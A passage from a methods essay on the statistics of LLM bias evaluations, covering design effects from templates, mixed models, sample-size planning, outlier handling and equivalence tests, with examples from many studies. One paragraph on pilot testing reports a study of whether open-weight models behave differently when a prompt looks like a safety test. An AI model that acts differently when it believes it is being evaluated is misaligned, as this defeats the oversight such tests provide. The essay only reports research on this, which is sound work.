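Some recent bias evaluations report more than a t-test. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models on two tasks and reported t-tests and rank-sum tests for both. The rank-sum test, the independent-samples counterpart of the signed-rank test, ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group's scores tend to be higher.

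In one task, the models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each version up to 50 times. In seven of the 20 comparisons between a woman and a man, the model gave the same rating every time, so neither test was defined. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. Bolzoni and Capraro rightly report these cases as undefined rather than non-significant. Gender may have no effect on such a model's judgment, or the rating may be so close to the end of the scale that gender cannot change it.

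Qwen3.6 rated abuse of a woman 1 every time and abuse of a man 7 every time, the largest gap the scale allows. The t-test is undefined because neither set of ratings varies, while the rank-sum test gives z = −9.95. Recording undefined tests as "no significant difference" would have reported the most extreme result in the study as an absence of bias.

The t-test and the rank-sum test agreed on significance wherever both were defined. This supports the conclusion that the results do not depend on the t-test's assumptions, but it isn't independent evidence for the results, since both tests use the same answers. The tests differed slightly on some non-significant results. In the other task, where the models guessed a child's gender from a stereotyped phrase, Copilot went against the stereotype slightly more often on average for feminine phrases than for masculine ones (0.160 and 0.135), but the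 rank-sum test showed a difference in the opposite direction. A few phrases with high scores could produce that pattern.

In *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, Zhou (2026) had six models estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many people hold a stereotyped view about a target group and how many hold the same view about a control group. For the 73 paired differences, Zhou calculated bootstrap intervals for the mean from 10,000 resamples and ran signed-rank tests, described as tests of the median. The mean differences ranged from 0.84 to 2.08, and all six bootstrap intervals excluded zero.

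The bootstrap and the signed-rank test together cover both the average and something close to the typical pair, and with 73 pairs, the bootstrap's overly narrow intervals are a minor problem. However, the main results table gives only the means and marks whether each bootstrap interval excludes zero. It omits the medians and signed-rank p-values, so readers cannot see whether the two methods give different results for any model.

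Zhou also removed one item at a time and found that the conclusions did not depend on any single item. For the difference between groups, this result was almost guaranteed. Ratings from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 points, so removing one of 73 pairs changes a mean in this range by at most about 0.08, far too little to reverse the sign of even the smallest mean. The check is more informative for the study's comparisons of formal and social-media wording, which have only 36 pairs each and include a mean of −0.08.

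## How many independent observations a set of templates contains

Pairs built from the same template are rarely independent because they tend to share its quirks. A researcher who writes 20 templates and fills each with 50 pairs of names gets 1,000 counterfactual pairs from only 20 sentences, and a quirk in one sentence can affect all 50 of its pairs.

### Twenty templates and fifty pairs of names

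The within-template correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in the paired differences that comes from the template. If ρ is 0, two pairs from the same template are no more alike than two pairs from different templates. If ρ is 1, all 50 pairs from a template have the same difference, and 49 of them add nothing. The design effect, a correction from survey statistics, is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the mean:

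design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pairs per template. With 50 pairs per template and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. Dividing the number of pairs by it gives the effective sample size, 1,000/15.7 ≈ 64.

If the total variance is 1, the template's share of 0.3 is averaged over only 20 templates and contributes 0.3/20 = 0.015 to the variance of the mean. The remaining 0.7 is averaged over all 1,000 pairs and contributes 0.7/1,000 = 0.0007. The sum is 0.0157, the same variance as a mean of 1/0.0157 ≈ 64 independent pairs, and nearly all of it comes from the templates. Doubling the number of name pairs to 100 therefore raises the effective sample size only to 65, and adding more names can never raise it above 20/0.3 ≈ 67. Using 40 templates with 25 name pairs each keeps the total at 1,000 pairs but raises the effective sample size to 122.

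An ordinary t-test on the 1,000 pairs underestimates the standard error by a factor of √15.7, or about 4, so a reported t of 4 should be about 1. If the model treats the two groups alike on average over all possible templates, the result will be significant about 62% of the time, instead of 5%.

Published evaluations report correlations in this range and higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 responses to 120 prompts and reports a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, which gives an effective sample size of 407. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, 8,830 responses to 350 prompts had an effective sample size of about 1,716, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Correcting them did not change the direction of any main effect. In *DiagnosticIQ*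 (2026), a benchmark that turns each industrial maintenance rule into about 45 questions, the correlation ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, so the whole benchmark carries about as much information as 130 independent questions.

These correlations are between scores, but a paired test needs the correlation between differences, which can be much lower because subtraction removes what the two texts share. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates the correlation from the differences. For nine pairs of models tested on academic questions from 14 subjects, the median correlation within subjects was 0.001. But each subject had about 859 questions, so even this small correlation nearly doubled the variance. For one pair of models, the design effect was 31.5.

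Correlations between differences can be much higher in bias evaluations. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) measured how models' answers change when the user mentions a disability, and found a correlation of 0.45 between response pairs that shared a question.

### Templates, names and repeated answers

The 50 name pairs also recur in all 20 templates, so they are a second source of correlation. A third source of variation is the model itself, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. If i stands for the template, j for the name pair and k for the repetition, each paired difference is the sum of five parts:

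dᵢⱼₖ = β + tᵢ + nⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here β is the average bias over all templates and names. The template adds tᵢ, the name pair adds nⱼ, and their combination adds cᵢⱼ. The term eᵢⱼₖ is random variation between repeated answers.

Suppose that templates account for 30% of the variance, name pairs for 10%, combinations for 40% and repeated answers for 20%. For T templates, N name pairs used in every template, and R repetitions, the variance of the mean is

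0.3/T + 0.1/N + 0.4/(TN) + 0.2/(TNR)

| Design | Paired differences | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 templates, 50 name pairs | 1,000 | 57 |
| The same, with ten repetitions | 10,000 | 57 |
| 20 templates, 100 name pairs | 2,000 | 61 |
| 40 templates, 25 name pairs | 1,000 | 83 |
| 200 templates, 5 name pairs | 1,000 | 45 |
| 1,000 templates, each with its own name pair | 1,000 | 1,000 |

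The shared names reduce the effective sample size of the original design from 64 to 57. Using 200 templates with only five name pairs makes it even smaller, because the result depends heavily on those five pairs.

Each kind of variation supports a different generalisation. Using many templates shows whether the bias would appear in other sentences, and using many names shows whether it would appear with other members of the group. Repeating a prompt shows only how the model would respond to the same prompt again. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an evaluation set with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Resampling the rows shows how the result would change with more rearrangements of those nine sentences, but evaluators need to know how it would change with nine different ones, which requires resampling the sentences. An employer who will only ever use one fixed prompt has no wider set of templates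 to generalise to, but most bias evaluations make claims about a model in general.

The choice of group terms can greatly affect the measured bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues tested 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and even the direction of a measured bias depended on the cue. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan tested BERT-large, an older model that predicts missing words, with 94 pairs of gendered words and again with seven common pairs such as "girl" and "boy". With the seven pairs, the bias score fell for all nine traits, and by more than half for six of them. The share of variance that gender explained stayed about the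 same, but their description of the method as slightly sensitive to the choice of words still seems an understatement.

Repeated answers to the same prompt add the fewest independent observations. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. More repetition cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same item. Repeating a prompt is still the right way to find out whether a model consistently rejects a particular applicant, but *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) points out that it cannot measure the variation due to phrasing.

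Repeated analyses of the same data can be mistaken for independent observations. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained classifiers to detect social groups from a model's internal representations, using five random splits of each dataset into training and test parts. When they treated the five results as independent, a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 22% to 37%.

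### Averaging before the test

The simplest remedy is to average the 50 differences from each template and run a t-test on the 20 averages, with 19 degrees of freedom. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that Miller recommends the same approach for repeated answers to one question. Averaging can change conclusions. *DiagnosticIQ* compared four pairs of closely matched top models using one value per rule and found no significant differences. For the top two models, the test on individual questions gave a p-value about a third as large.

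Averaging by template accounts for variation among templates but not among names. All 20 averages use the same name pairs, so if the list happens to contain men's names that the model favors, those names raise every average and the test cannot detect the problem. The result therefore applies to new templates only when they are used with the same names. Averaging by name pair gives a result that applies to new names only when they are used with the same templates.

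In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into about 1,000 templates per task, and tested 16 models in three languages with four prompt formats. This produced 1.9 billion data points. If those were independent, a standardised difference of 0.00005 would be significant. They calculated one average per entity (each politician, country or company) before each test, so the politicians supply at most 984 observations, however many sentences mention them.

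Averaging also changes what a standardised difference means. Female politicians had an average score of 0.075 and male politicians −0.019, a gap of 0.094. Elbouanani and colleagues had standardised the scores within each template, so for a single response the gap is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is negligible by their thresholds. Averaging over thousands of responses removed most of the other variation, and the same gap became a Cohen's d of 0.99, which counts as large. The smaller figure measures how much a politician's gender is associated with a change in one judgment, and the larger one measures how clearly the two groups of politicians differ on average, so comparing the 0.99 with a d from individual pairs would be misleading.

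### Clustered standard errors and mixed models

Clustered standard errors keep all 1,000 pairs in the analysis but allow for correlation within templates. The calculation first adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each template. It then sums the squares of the 20 totals, takes the square root and divides by 1,000. An effect shared by all 50 pairs from a template accumulates in that template's total, whereas independent deviations mostly cancel. If every template has the same number of pairs, the result is almost the same as the standard error calculated from the template averages.

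This method needs many clusters. *GYROval* cites a recommended minimum of about 50 and gives a false positive rate of 8–12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters. With only 20 templates, the t-test on averages is safer because its threshold accounts for the small number of templates.

Researchers can also cluster standard errors by both template and name. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked models 116 survey questions under up to 2,700 biographical profiles and clustered standard errors by both question and profile. The large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. A bootstrap can account for one kind of cluster by resampling whole templates or questions instead of individual pairs, as *I Am Not a Kiddo!* did 5,000 times. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a function for this.

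A mixed-effects model estimates the different sources of variation from the data. With one answer per prompt, the equation for dᵢⱼₖ above becomes this model in the notation of the statistics program R:

difference ~ 1 + (1 | template) + (1 | name_pair)

The first 1 stands for β, the average bias the researcher wants to test. The terms in brackets are random effects, which treat the templates and name pairs as samples from larger populations. Without repeated answers, the model cannot separate cᵢⱼ from eᵢⱼₖ, so both go into the remaining error.

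Other studies choose random effects to suit their designs. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) uses them for the question and for each run's random seed. Bhatnagar's *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) uses one for the prompt because the same prompts recurred in six languages, and a translation is not an independent item. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which analysed 24,669 observations from 2,186 texts, differences between texts accounted for 57–58% of the variation that the other variables left unexplained.

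Shrestha and colleagues applied a mixed model to scores instead of differences:

association score ~ gender + (1 | template) + (1 | trait word)

They also weighted each sentence by the inverse of its perplexity, so that unusual sentences count for less and nobody has to decide which ones to delete. Their scores for two earlier studies of gender bias matched the originals in direction and were mostly similar in size.

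However, a template in this model can only raise or lower the scores for both genders by the same amount, so the gap between them is the same in every template. A claim about bias depends on whether the gap itself varies, and Shrestha and colleagues' results show that it does. For words describing empathy, BERT-large had a gap of 2.49 in templates without the word "personality" and 0.07 in templates with it. Across all six templates, the gap was 0.99 and statistically significant.

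Two of the six templates lack the word. If each template's gap equalled the figure for its type, the six gaps would have a mean of 0.88 (t = 1.7, p = 0.15). The result may well hold for those six templates, but six templates are weak evidence about other sentences. Replacing (1 | template) with (1 + gender | template) would let the gap vary between templates, although six are too few to estimate that variation well.

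### One template or many

*BiAxisBias* found more instability between different wordings than between identical calls. It also measured how much accuracy an evaluation loses by relying on a single template. Its full data contain eight models' responses to 200 stereotype statements under 401 templates, which vary the task, the role given to the model, the sentiment of the prompt and the wording. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 200 responses per model from 360 of these templates and compared each sample's bias score with the score from all 360.

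| How the 200 responses were chosen | Average error (percentage points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Spread evenly over 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Spreading the responses reduced the error by more than 80% without requiring more of them, and random selection worked about as well as careful balancing. The error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the first two rows give a rough effective sample size of 200 × (1.86/10.63)² ≈ 6. By this estimate, 200 responses from one template were about as informative as six spread over many.

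That figure would probably be higher for templates that differ only in wording, because part of the error came from changes in task and role. The full set of 360 templates is also only a reference point, and an entirely new set could give a different score.

Having many templates doesn't help much if they all share an artificial style. Hai and Li asked a language model to paraphrase template sentences and kept 208 pairs in which both paraphrases still contained the group term. They measured how far apart a model's internal representations of the two groups were, relative to the spread within each group. Across three models and four kinds of bias, this separation was 24% to 57% as large with the paraphrases as with the original templates.

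Hai and Li measured internal representations, so their result doesn't show that biases in models' answers would halve. Their measure also resembles a standardised difference, so it can shrink merely because more varied paraphrases increase the spread within groups. In a bias evaluation that replaces templates with natural sentences, d_z could shrink for the same reason, even if the mean paired difference stayed the same.

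### Sentences written by a language model

A language model can write hundreds of test sentences without a fixed template. In *BiasTestGPT*, Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a group term and an attribute, such as a profession, and asked for a natural sentence containing both. ChatGPT then wrote the matching sentence for the other group. The team generated 7,236 sentences for 17 bias specifications, 120 to 1,000 for each. Samples of 200 had more distinct words than sentences written by crowd workers.

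Sentences with varied vocabulary are not necessarily independent. Two sentences can share almost no words and still describe the same situation, such as an executive's success. The attributes also recur, with an average of 15 to 21 sentences per attribute in every specification. If a model strongly associates nurses with women, all the sentences about nurses are likely to show it. The 800 sentences about gender and professions cover only 40 professions, so a claim about professions in general rests on closer to 40 independent observations than to 800.

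Elbouanani and colleagues tried to prevent repetition by giving GPT-5.1 five randomly chosen keywords for each template. Other models they tried often wrote repetitive sentences. Most correlations between the entities' bias scores from generated texts and those from real texts were above 0.8. This is good evidence that the two kinds of text capture similar differences between entities, but it does not show how many independent observations 1,000 templates provide.

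Researchers can investigate that by generating the whole set again. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had a language model rewrite its test variations with three random seeds for each of nine concepts in a hiring task. The standard deviation of the estimated bias across seeds averaged 0.64 percentage points, which matters little for a bias of 10 points but a lot for a bias of 1 point. However, all three sets came from the same generator and instructions, so that figure would not reflect any patterns they share. Researchers can also calculate the correlation between paired differences that share an attribute, a keyword or a generation request, and cluster by whichever of these shows meaningful correlation.

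### When one template looks like fifty outliers

Clustering also affects outlier removal. Suppose the differences average 0.1 in favour of men in 19 of the 20 templates and 4.0 in the last, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each template. The 1,000 differences then have a mean of 0.295 and a standard deviation of 0.90, so a three-standard-deviation rule has an upper limit of 3.0 and deletes all 50 pairs from the last template. If the researcher reports only that 5% of pairs were outliers, readers would think there were 50 separate unusual cases, although all 50 pairs came from the same sentence.

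| | All 20 templates | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.295 | 0.100 |
| t from individual pairs | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| t from template averages | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| Share of variance due to templates | 89% | about 0 |

The ordinary t-test gives almost the same t before and after deletion, although the estimated bias falls by two thirds. When the test uses template averages, t rises from 1.5 to 10.3. This is the extreme observation paradox again, caused here by a template instead of a single résumé. Deletion also removes the evidence of clustering, so a researcher who estimates the within-template correlation afterwards will conclude that the remaining 950 pairs are practically independent.

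The three-standard-deviation rule can delete a whole template only if there are enough templates. If T templates have equally many pairs, and the pairs in one extreme template all have the same difference, those pairs can lie at most about √(T − 1) standard deviations from the mean. That is 4.4 for 20 templates and just under 3 for ten. With ten or fewer templates, the rule therefore keeps such a template, however large the difference. The rules based on quartiles and medians can delete an extreme template from a much smaller set.

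The rule may also delete only part of a template. If the differences within each template had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the rule would delete about 47 of the 50 pairs and keep the three least extreme. It makes more sense to judge the template as a whole. If its wording breaks when the names change, all 50 pairs are faulty and the researcher should repair or drop the template. If the wording is sound, the model may be strongly biased in that context, and new templates about the same situation would show whether the bias comes from the situation or from one sentence.

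## How many pairs are needed to detect a bias

Before running a model, researchers can choose the smallest bias they want to detect and from that calculate how many pairs they need. Such planning is probably rare. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

### Where the factor of 2.8 comes from

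Suppose that the true mean difference is δ and the paired differences have a standard deviation of σ, so that the standard error is σ/√n. A test at the 5% level calls the observed mean significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If δ is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all samples will fall short by chance, and power is only 50%. For 80% power, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Therefore

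δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n = 2.8 × σ/√n

The standardised difference d_z is δ/σ, so

n = (2.8/d_z)²

The t-test's threshold is slightly above 1.96, which adds about two pairs.

| True d_z | Pairs for 80% power | Pairs for 90% power | Power with 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 787 | 1,053 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 199 | 265 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 119 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 44 | 93% |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed. The usual target of 80% power is only a convention, and it means missing about one in five real biases of that size.

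Planning should start from a difference that would matter, measured in the original units. If that difference is 0.1 points on a ten-point scale and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, d_z is 0.2 and the evaluation needs 199 pairs. If the standard deviation is 1, it needs 787. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends sizing studies for a clinically important difference, but notes that acceptable thresholds for many metrics are still unsettled.

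For a fixed number of pairs n, the smallest detectable d_z is 2.8/√n. For the 236 pairs in the RedditBias test set on Muslims and Christians, that is about 0.18. A true d_z of 0.1 would give a significant result in only a third of such test sets, so the benchmark's non-significant results for race and queerness are compatible with biases of that size.

The same calculation helps interpret other published results. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.28 for 100 pairs. Its gender swap had an effect of 0.12, which 100 pairs would detect only 22% of the time. The paper sensibly treats this result as no more than an indication of direction.

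*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends simulation when a design is too complicated for a power formula. Researchers generate thousands of artificial datasets containing the difference they want to detect, run the planned test on each, and count the significant results. The simulation should include any exclusion rule. Repeating it with a true difference of zero estimates the false positive rate.

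### More pairs, more templates or more answers

The n in the formula is the number of independent pairs. The 1,000 pairs from 20 templates would be enough to detect a d_z of 0.09 if they were independent. Their effective sample size is only about 64, which raises the smallest detectable d_z to 0.35. A t-test on the 20 template averages has a higher threshold, which raises it to about 0.37.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on a maths benchmark that fills templates with new names and numbers. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Going from five to ten problems per template would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%. These figures are for one model's scores, and paired differences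 are often less correlated within templates.

Miller gives a planning formula that also covers repeated answers. He wrote it for comparing two models, but it works equally well for one model's scores on the two versions of a text:

n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across pairs of the true difference between the two versions, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of repeated answers to each version, and K is the number of answers per version. In one of his examples, repeated answers do not vary, ω² is 1/9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions.

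Another example has 198 questions, and both answer variances are 1/6. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and no amount of repetition could lower it below 6.6. Using the same number of calls to ask 1,980 different questions once each would lower it to 4.2. Repetition is therefore mainly useful when new pairs are hard to write.

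If another language model scores the answers, adding pairs cannot remove that judge's own bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that the error from a judge's preference for particular systems does not change with the number of test items and shrinks only with more judges. By the same logic, a judge that marks down answers about women will shift every paired difference, and a larger sample will make that shift more statistically significant.

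### A stable score can still be imprecise

Some researchers choose their sample size by checking when the score settles. In *FAIRPAIR*, Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) gave models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA prompts about John and Jane in various occupations. The models continued each prompt many times, and a program rewrote John's continuations to be about Jane. The metric compares the average dissimilarity between the two sets of continuations with the dissimilarity within each set, and a value of 1 means that changing the name made no more difference than random variation. The team used 100 samples, which is around where the measured bias began to settle for most models according to the paper's text, although a figure caption puts that point at about 300.

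A running average becomes smoother as values are added, because the hundredth value can move it by only a hundredth of that value's distance from the average. This happens whatever size of bias the researcher wants to find. With 100 independent differences, power is 80% for a d_z of 0.28 but 17% for 0.1. FairPair's samples were also repeated continuations of the same prompts, so they give little information about other sentences.

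Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues found significant results (p < 0.001) for every model except the smallest GPT-2. But on the word-overlap version of the metric, three of the models with significant results scored 1.00 to two decimal places. The evaluation could detect differences far too small to matter for the prompts it used, and this couldn't be seen from the point at which the score settled either.

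### Yes/no decisions

With yes/no answers, an evaluation needs at least six changed decisions, all favouring the same group, to reach significance in McNemar's exact test.

Suppose a model rejects 5% of women because of their names and never does the same to men. A sample of 100 pairs has only a 38% chance of containing six or more changed decisions. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 157 pairs.

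Changes in the other direction make the bias harder to detect. If a share q of all pairs change and the gap between the groups is Δ, the differences have a variance of q − Δ², and the approximate sample size is

n = 2.8² × (q − Δ²) / Δ²

| Yes only for the man | Yes only for the woman | Gap (points) | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5 | 149 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 463 |
| 2% | 0% | 2 | 385 |
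| 6% | 4% | 2 | 1,954 |

The first row shows that the exact test needs somewhat more pairs than the formula gives. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs in their hiring audit, but about 1,000 independent pairs would have been enough to detect GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.1 points.

*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) gives a well-known estimate that is much higher, for systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. If such a system is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, researchers would need 11,903 sentences to show with 95% confidence that it is biased. That is 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, then the largest dataset of its kind.

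That figure is too pessimistic for planning, because it comes from a bound that holds for any distribution and assumes the largest possible variance. The ordinary formula for two independent proportions gives at most 3,140 sentences for 80% power, and WinoBias has 3,160. For a gap of 2 points, however, the formula can give nearly 20,000, so Ethayarajh was right that the existing datasets could not settle questions about small biases.

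### Pilots and staged testing

Researchers usually have to estimate the standard deviation from earlier data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends using pilot data from language models, because the models' responses vary less than people's.

A pilot can take more model calls than a full evaluation. Qiu's took 2,560, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so it is worth running only if several evaluations reuse it. Using earlier results on the same benchmark requires no new calls. On a software repair benchmark, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict, with a median error of 1%, how much the spread of a typical system's score would grow if the tasks came from only two repositories.

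Estimating the difference itself from a pilot is riskier. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a safety test. From a pilot with 20 items, they forecast that four comparisons would need 103, 274, 439 and 884 items for 80% power. The comparison needing 103 items had the largest difference in the pilot, 11.8 percentage points. If the true difference were half that, it would need more than 400 items. Their planned 480 would still be enough. They chose 480 to meet a fixed target of detecting a 10-point difference, which is safer than relying on the pilot's estimate.

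Card and colleagues warn that researchers who keep adding pairs until the result is significant will always get a significant result eventually, even when there is no difference. A valid alternative is to plan several tests in advance, with stricter thresholds for the early ones. *Biases in the Blind Spot* begins with about 200 inputs and doubles the number per group at each stage. Under its rule, a single comparison tested at the 5% level would need p < 0.0056 to stop halfway through the data, and p < 0.0001 to stop after a quarter. The method also drops a comparison once it has almost no chance of becoming significant. Together with its other filters, this reduced the cost by about a third.

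### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose the true d_z is 0.1 and a researcher tests 50 pairs. The observed d_z must exceed 0.28 to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true value.

| Pairs (true d_z = 0.1) | Power | Average exaggeration when significant | Significant in the wrong direction |
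|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 3.4 times | 4% of significant results |
| 236 | 33% | 1.7 times | below 0.1% |
| 787 | 80% | 1.1 times | practically none |

If researchers publish mainly significant results, a literature of small studies will make models look more biased than they are. It may also contain contradictory findings about which group a model favours.

In an example from Card and colleagues with yes/no outcomes, two systems differ in accuracy by 2 percentage points and disagree on 10% of items. With 500 test items, power is about 25%, and significant results overestimate the gap by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

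They found that such conditions were common in language-processing research at the time. For MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 items, they estimated that a new system had to improve by 1.62 points for the comparison to have 80% power, but papers claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points. Across a larger set of comparisons, they predicted that only 46% had adequate power. In a separate survey of human ratings, 69% of experiments used 100 items or fewer. The same arithmetic applies to any bias evaluation of similar size, although those benchmarks are now obsolete.

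Calculating power from the observed difference after the test gives no information beyond the p-value. A result with p = 0.05, for example, always gives a power of about 50%. The smallest detectable d_z avoids this problem because it depends on the number of pairs, not on the result.

### Showing that a bias is small

A non-significant result may mean that the bias is small or that the sample is too small to detect it. When Yang and colleagues found few significant effects in medical data, they warned that their datasets were small and that a null result did not necessarily mean no effect. In very large samples, by contrast, even trivial differences become significant. This problem affected *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which used more than 11,000 paired trials to study whether models can report on their own computation.

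Equivalence testing deals with both problems. The researcher states a tolerable difference, Δ, then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is above −Δ and one for whether it is below Δ. If both are significant at the 5% level, the data rule out a difference as large as Δ in either direction. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

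Suppose a model rates men's résumés 0.03 points higher on average, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the tolerable difference is 0.1.

| Pairs | p-value of the paired t-test | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | −0.09 to 0.15 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 0.40 | −0.03 to 0.09 | Any bias is smaller than 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.00002 | 0.02 to 0.04 | There is a bias, but it is smaller than 0.1 |

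With 200 pairs, the standard error is 0.5/√200 = 0.035. The estimate of 0.03 is (0.03 + 0.1)/0.035 = 3.7 standard errors above −0.1 and (0.1 − 0.03)/0.035 = 2.0 standard errors below 0.1. Both distances exceed the one-sided threshold of 1.65. A t-test alone would have put the first two rows in the same category and made the third look the worst.

An equivalence test needs about (2.93 × σ/Δ)² pairs for 80% power if the true difference is zero, or roughly 215 in this example. It needs many more if the true difference is close to Δ.

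In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models for bias in hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. An earlier study had found that models rated minority applicants higher when judging them one at a time but ranked some of them lower in direct comparisons. None of the audit's 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction for multiple testing. But the first estimate for hiring rankings had an interval from −0.15 to 0.20 positions, wide enough to include the earlier study's largest ranking penalty of 0.067 positions.

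They then collected more hiring rankings, using 0.067 as the tolerable difference. The interval narrowed to between −0.044 and 0.060, and the equivalence test ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, the data ruled out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 respectively, so a penalty of the published size remains possible there. The ranking differences were non-significant in all three domains, but only in hiring is there evidence that any penalty is smaller than the published one.

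Choosing the tolerance, Δ, is the hard part. Vohra and Ravikiran took theirs from the earlier study, so their test can show that an effect is smaller than the published one but not that it is harmless. *Relative Bias* (2025) sets the tolerance from the variation among other models, so a model could pass because the others are inconsistent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 percentage points because the differences that mattered were 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with 3 and 7. For hiring decisions, the choice is ethical and perhaps legal, because a tolerance of half a percentage point accepts up to 50 lost interviews per 10,000 applicants.

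When there is no defensible Δ, a researcher can report the smallest Δ that the data would support, which is 0.088 in the example with 200 pairs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and rightly calls such values exclusion bounds, not proof of equivalence, since nobody decided beforehand that a difference of that size would be acceptable.

Because the test checks only the mean, a model can also pass if frequent small advantages for men and rare large ones for women cancel out.

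### Outliers and the appearance of power

Extreme pairs reduce power because they increase the standard deviation. Suppose the mean difference is 0.1 in favour of men. In 95% of pairs the standard deviation is 0.5, and in the other 5% it is 3. The overall standard deviation is then √(0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 9) = 0.83, which lowers d_z from 0.2 to 0.12 and raises the number of pairs needed for 80% power from 199 to about 540.

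A small pilot can easily miss the more variable 5% of pairs. With 20 pairs, there is a 36% chance that it includes none of them. The researcher would then probably plan for about 199 pairs, and the full evaluation would have only about 40% power.

Deleting the highly variable pairs from a sample of 200 would raise power to about 78%. This is a real gain if those pairs' differences came from scoring errors unrelated to the bias. But if the differences are genuine and average −1.9, the model's overall mean difference is zero, and the test would give a false positive for that mean about 78% of the time.

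The remaining pairs look identical whether there is a real average difference or the average is zero, so a higher rate of significant results cannot show that deleting outliers has restored power. More pairs would make a real average difference easier to detect and, if the average is zero, would narrow the interval around zero.

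## What the difference is compared with, and how many tests are run

A paired t-test compares the mean difference with zero. Zero is the right baseline only if the change in wording has no effect beyond changing the group, and language models often react to trivial changes in wording. If a model changes 15 diagnoses in 100 when "he" becomes "she", some of those might also have changed if "somewhat" had become "fairly". Researchers also seldom run just one test, and each additional test is another chance of a false positive.

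### Comparing a group swap with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues compare each group swap with a baseline edit, a change of wording that should not affect the answer. Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the swap. A language model writes the paraphrase, with up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the swap's share. The shares need to match because changing more tokens changes more answers. When a small Llama model judged whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

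Each prompt then has an original, a swapped and a paraphrased version. From the model's probabilities for the possible answers, Yang and colleagues calculate how far each edit moved the model. One of their measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For each prompt they compute

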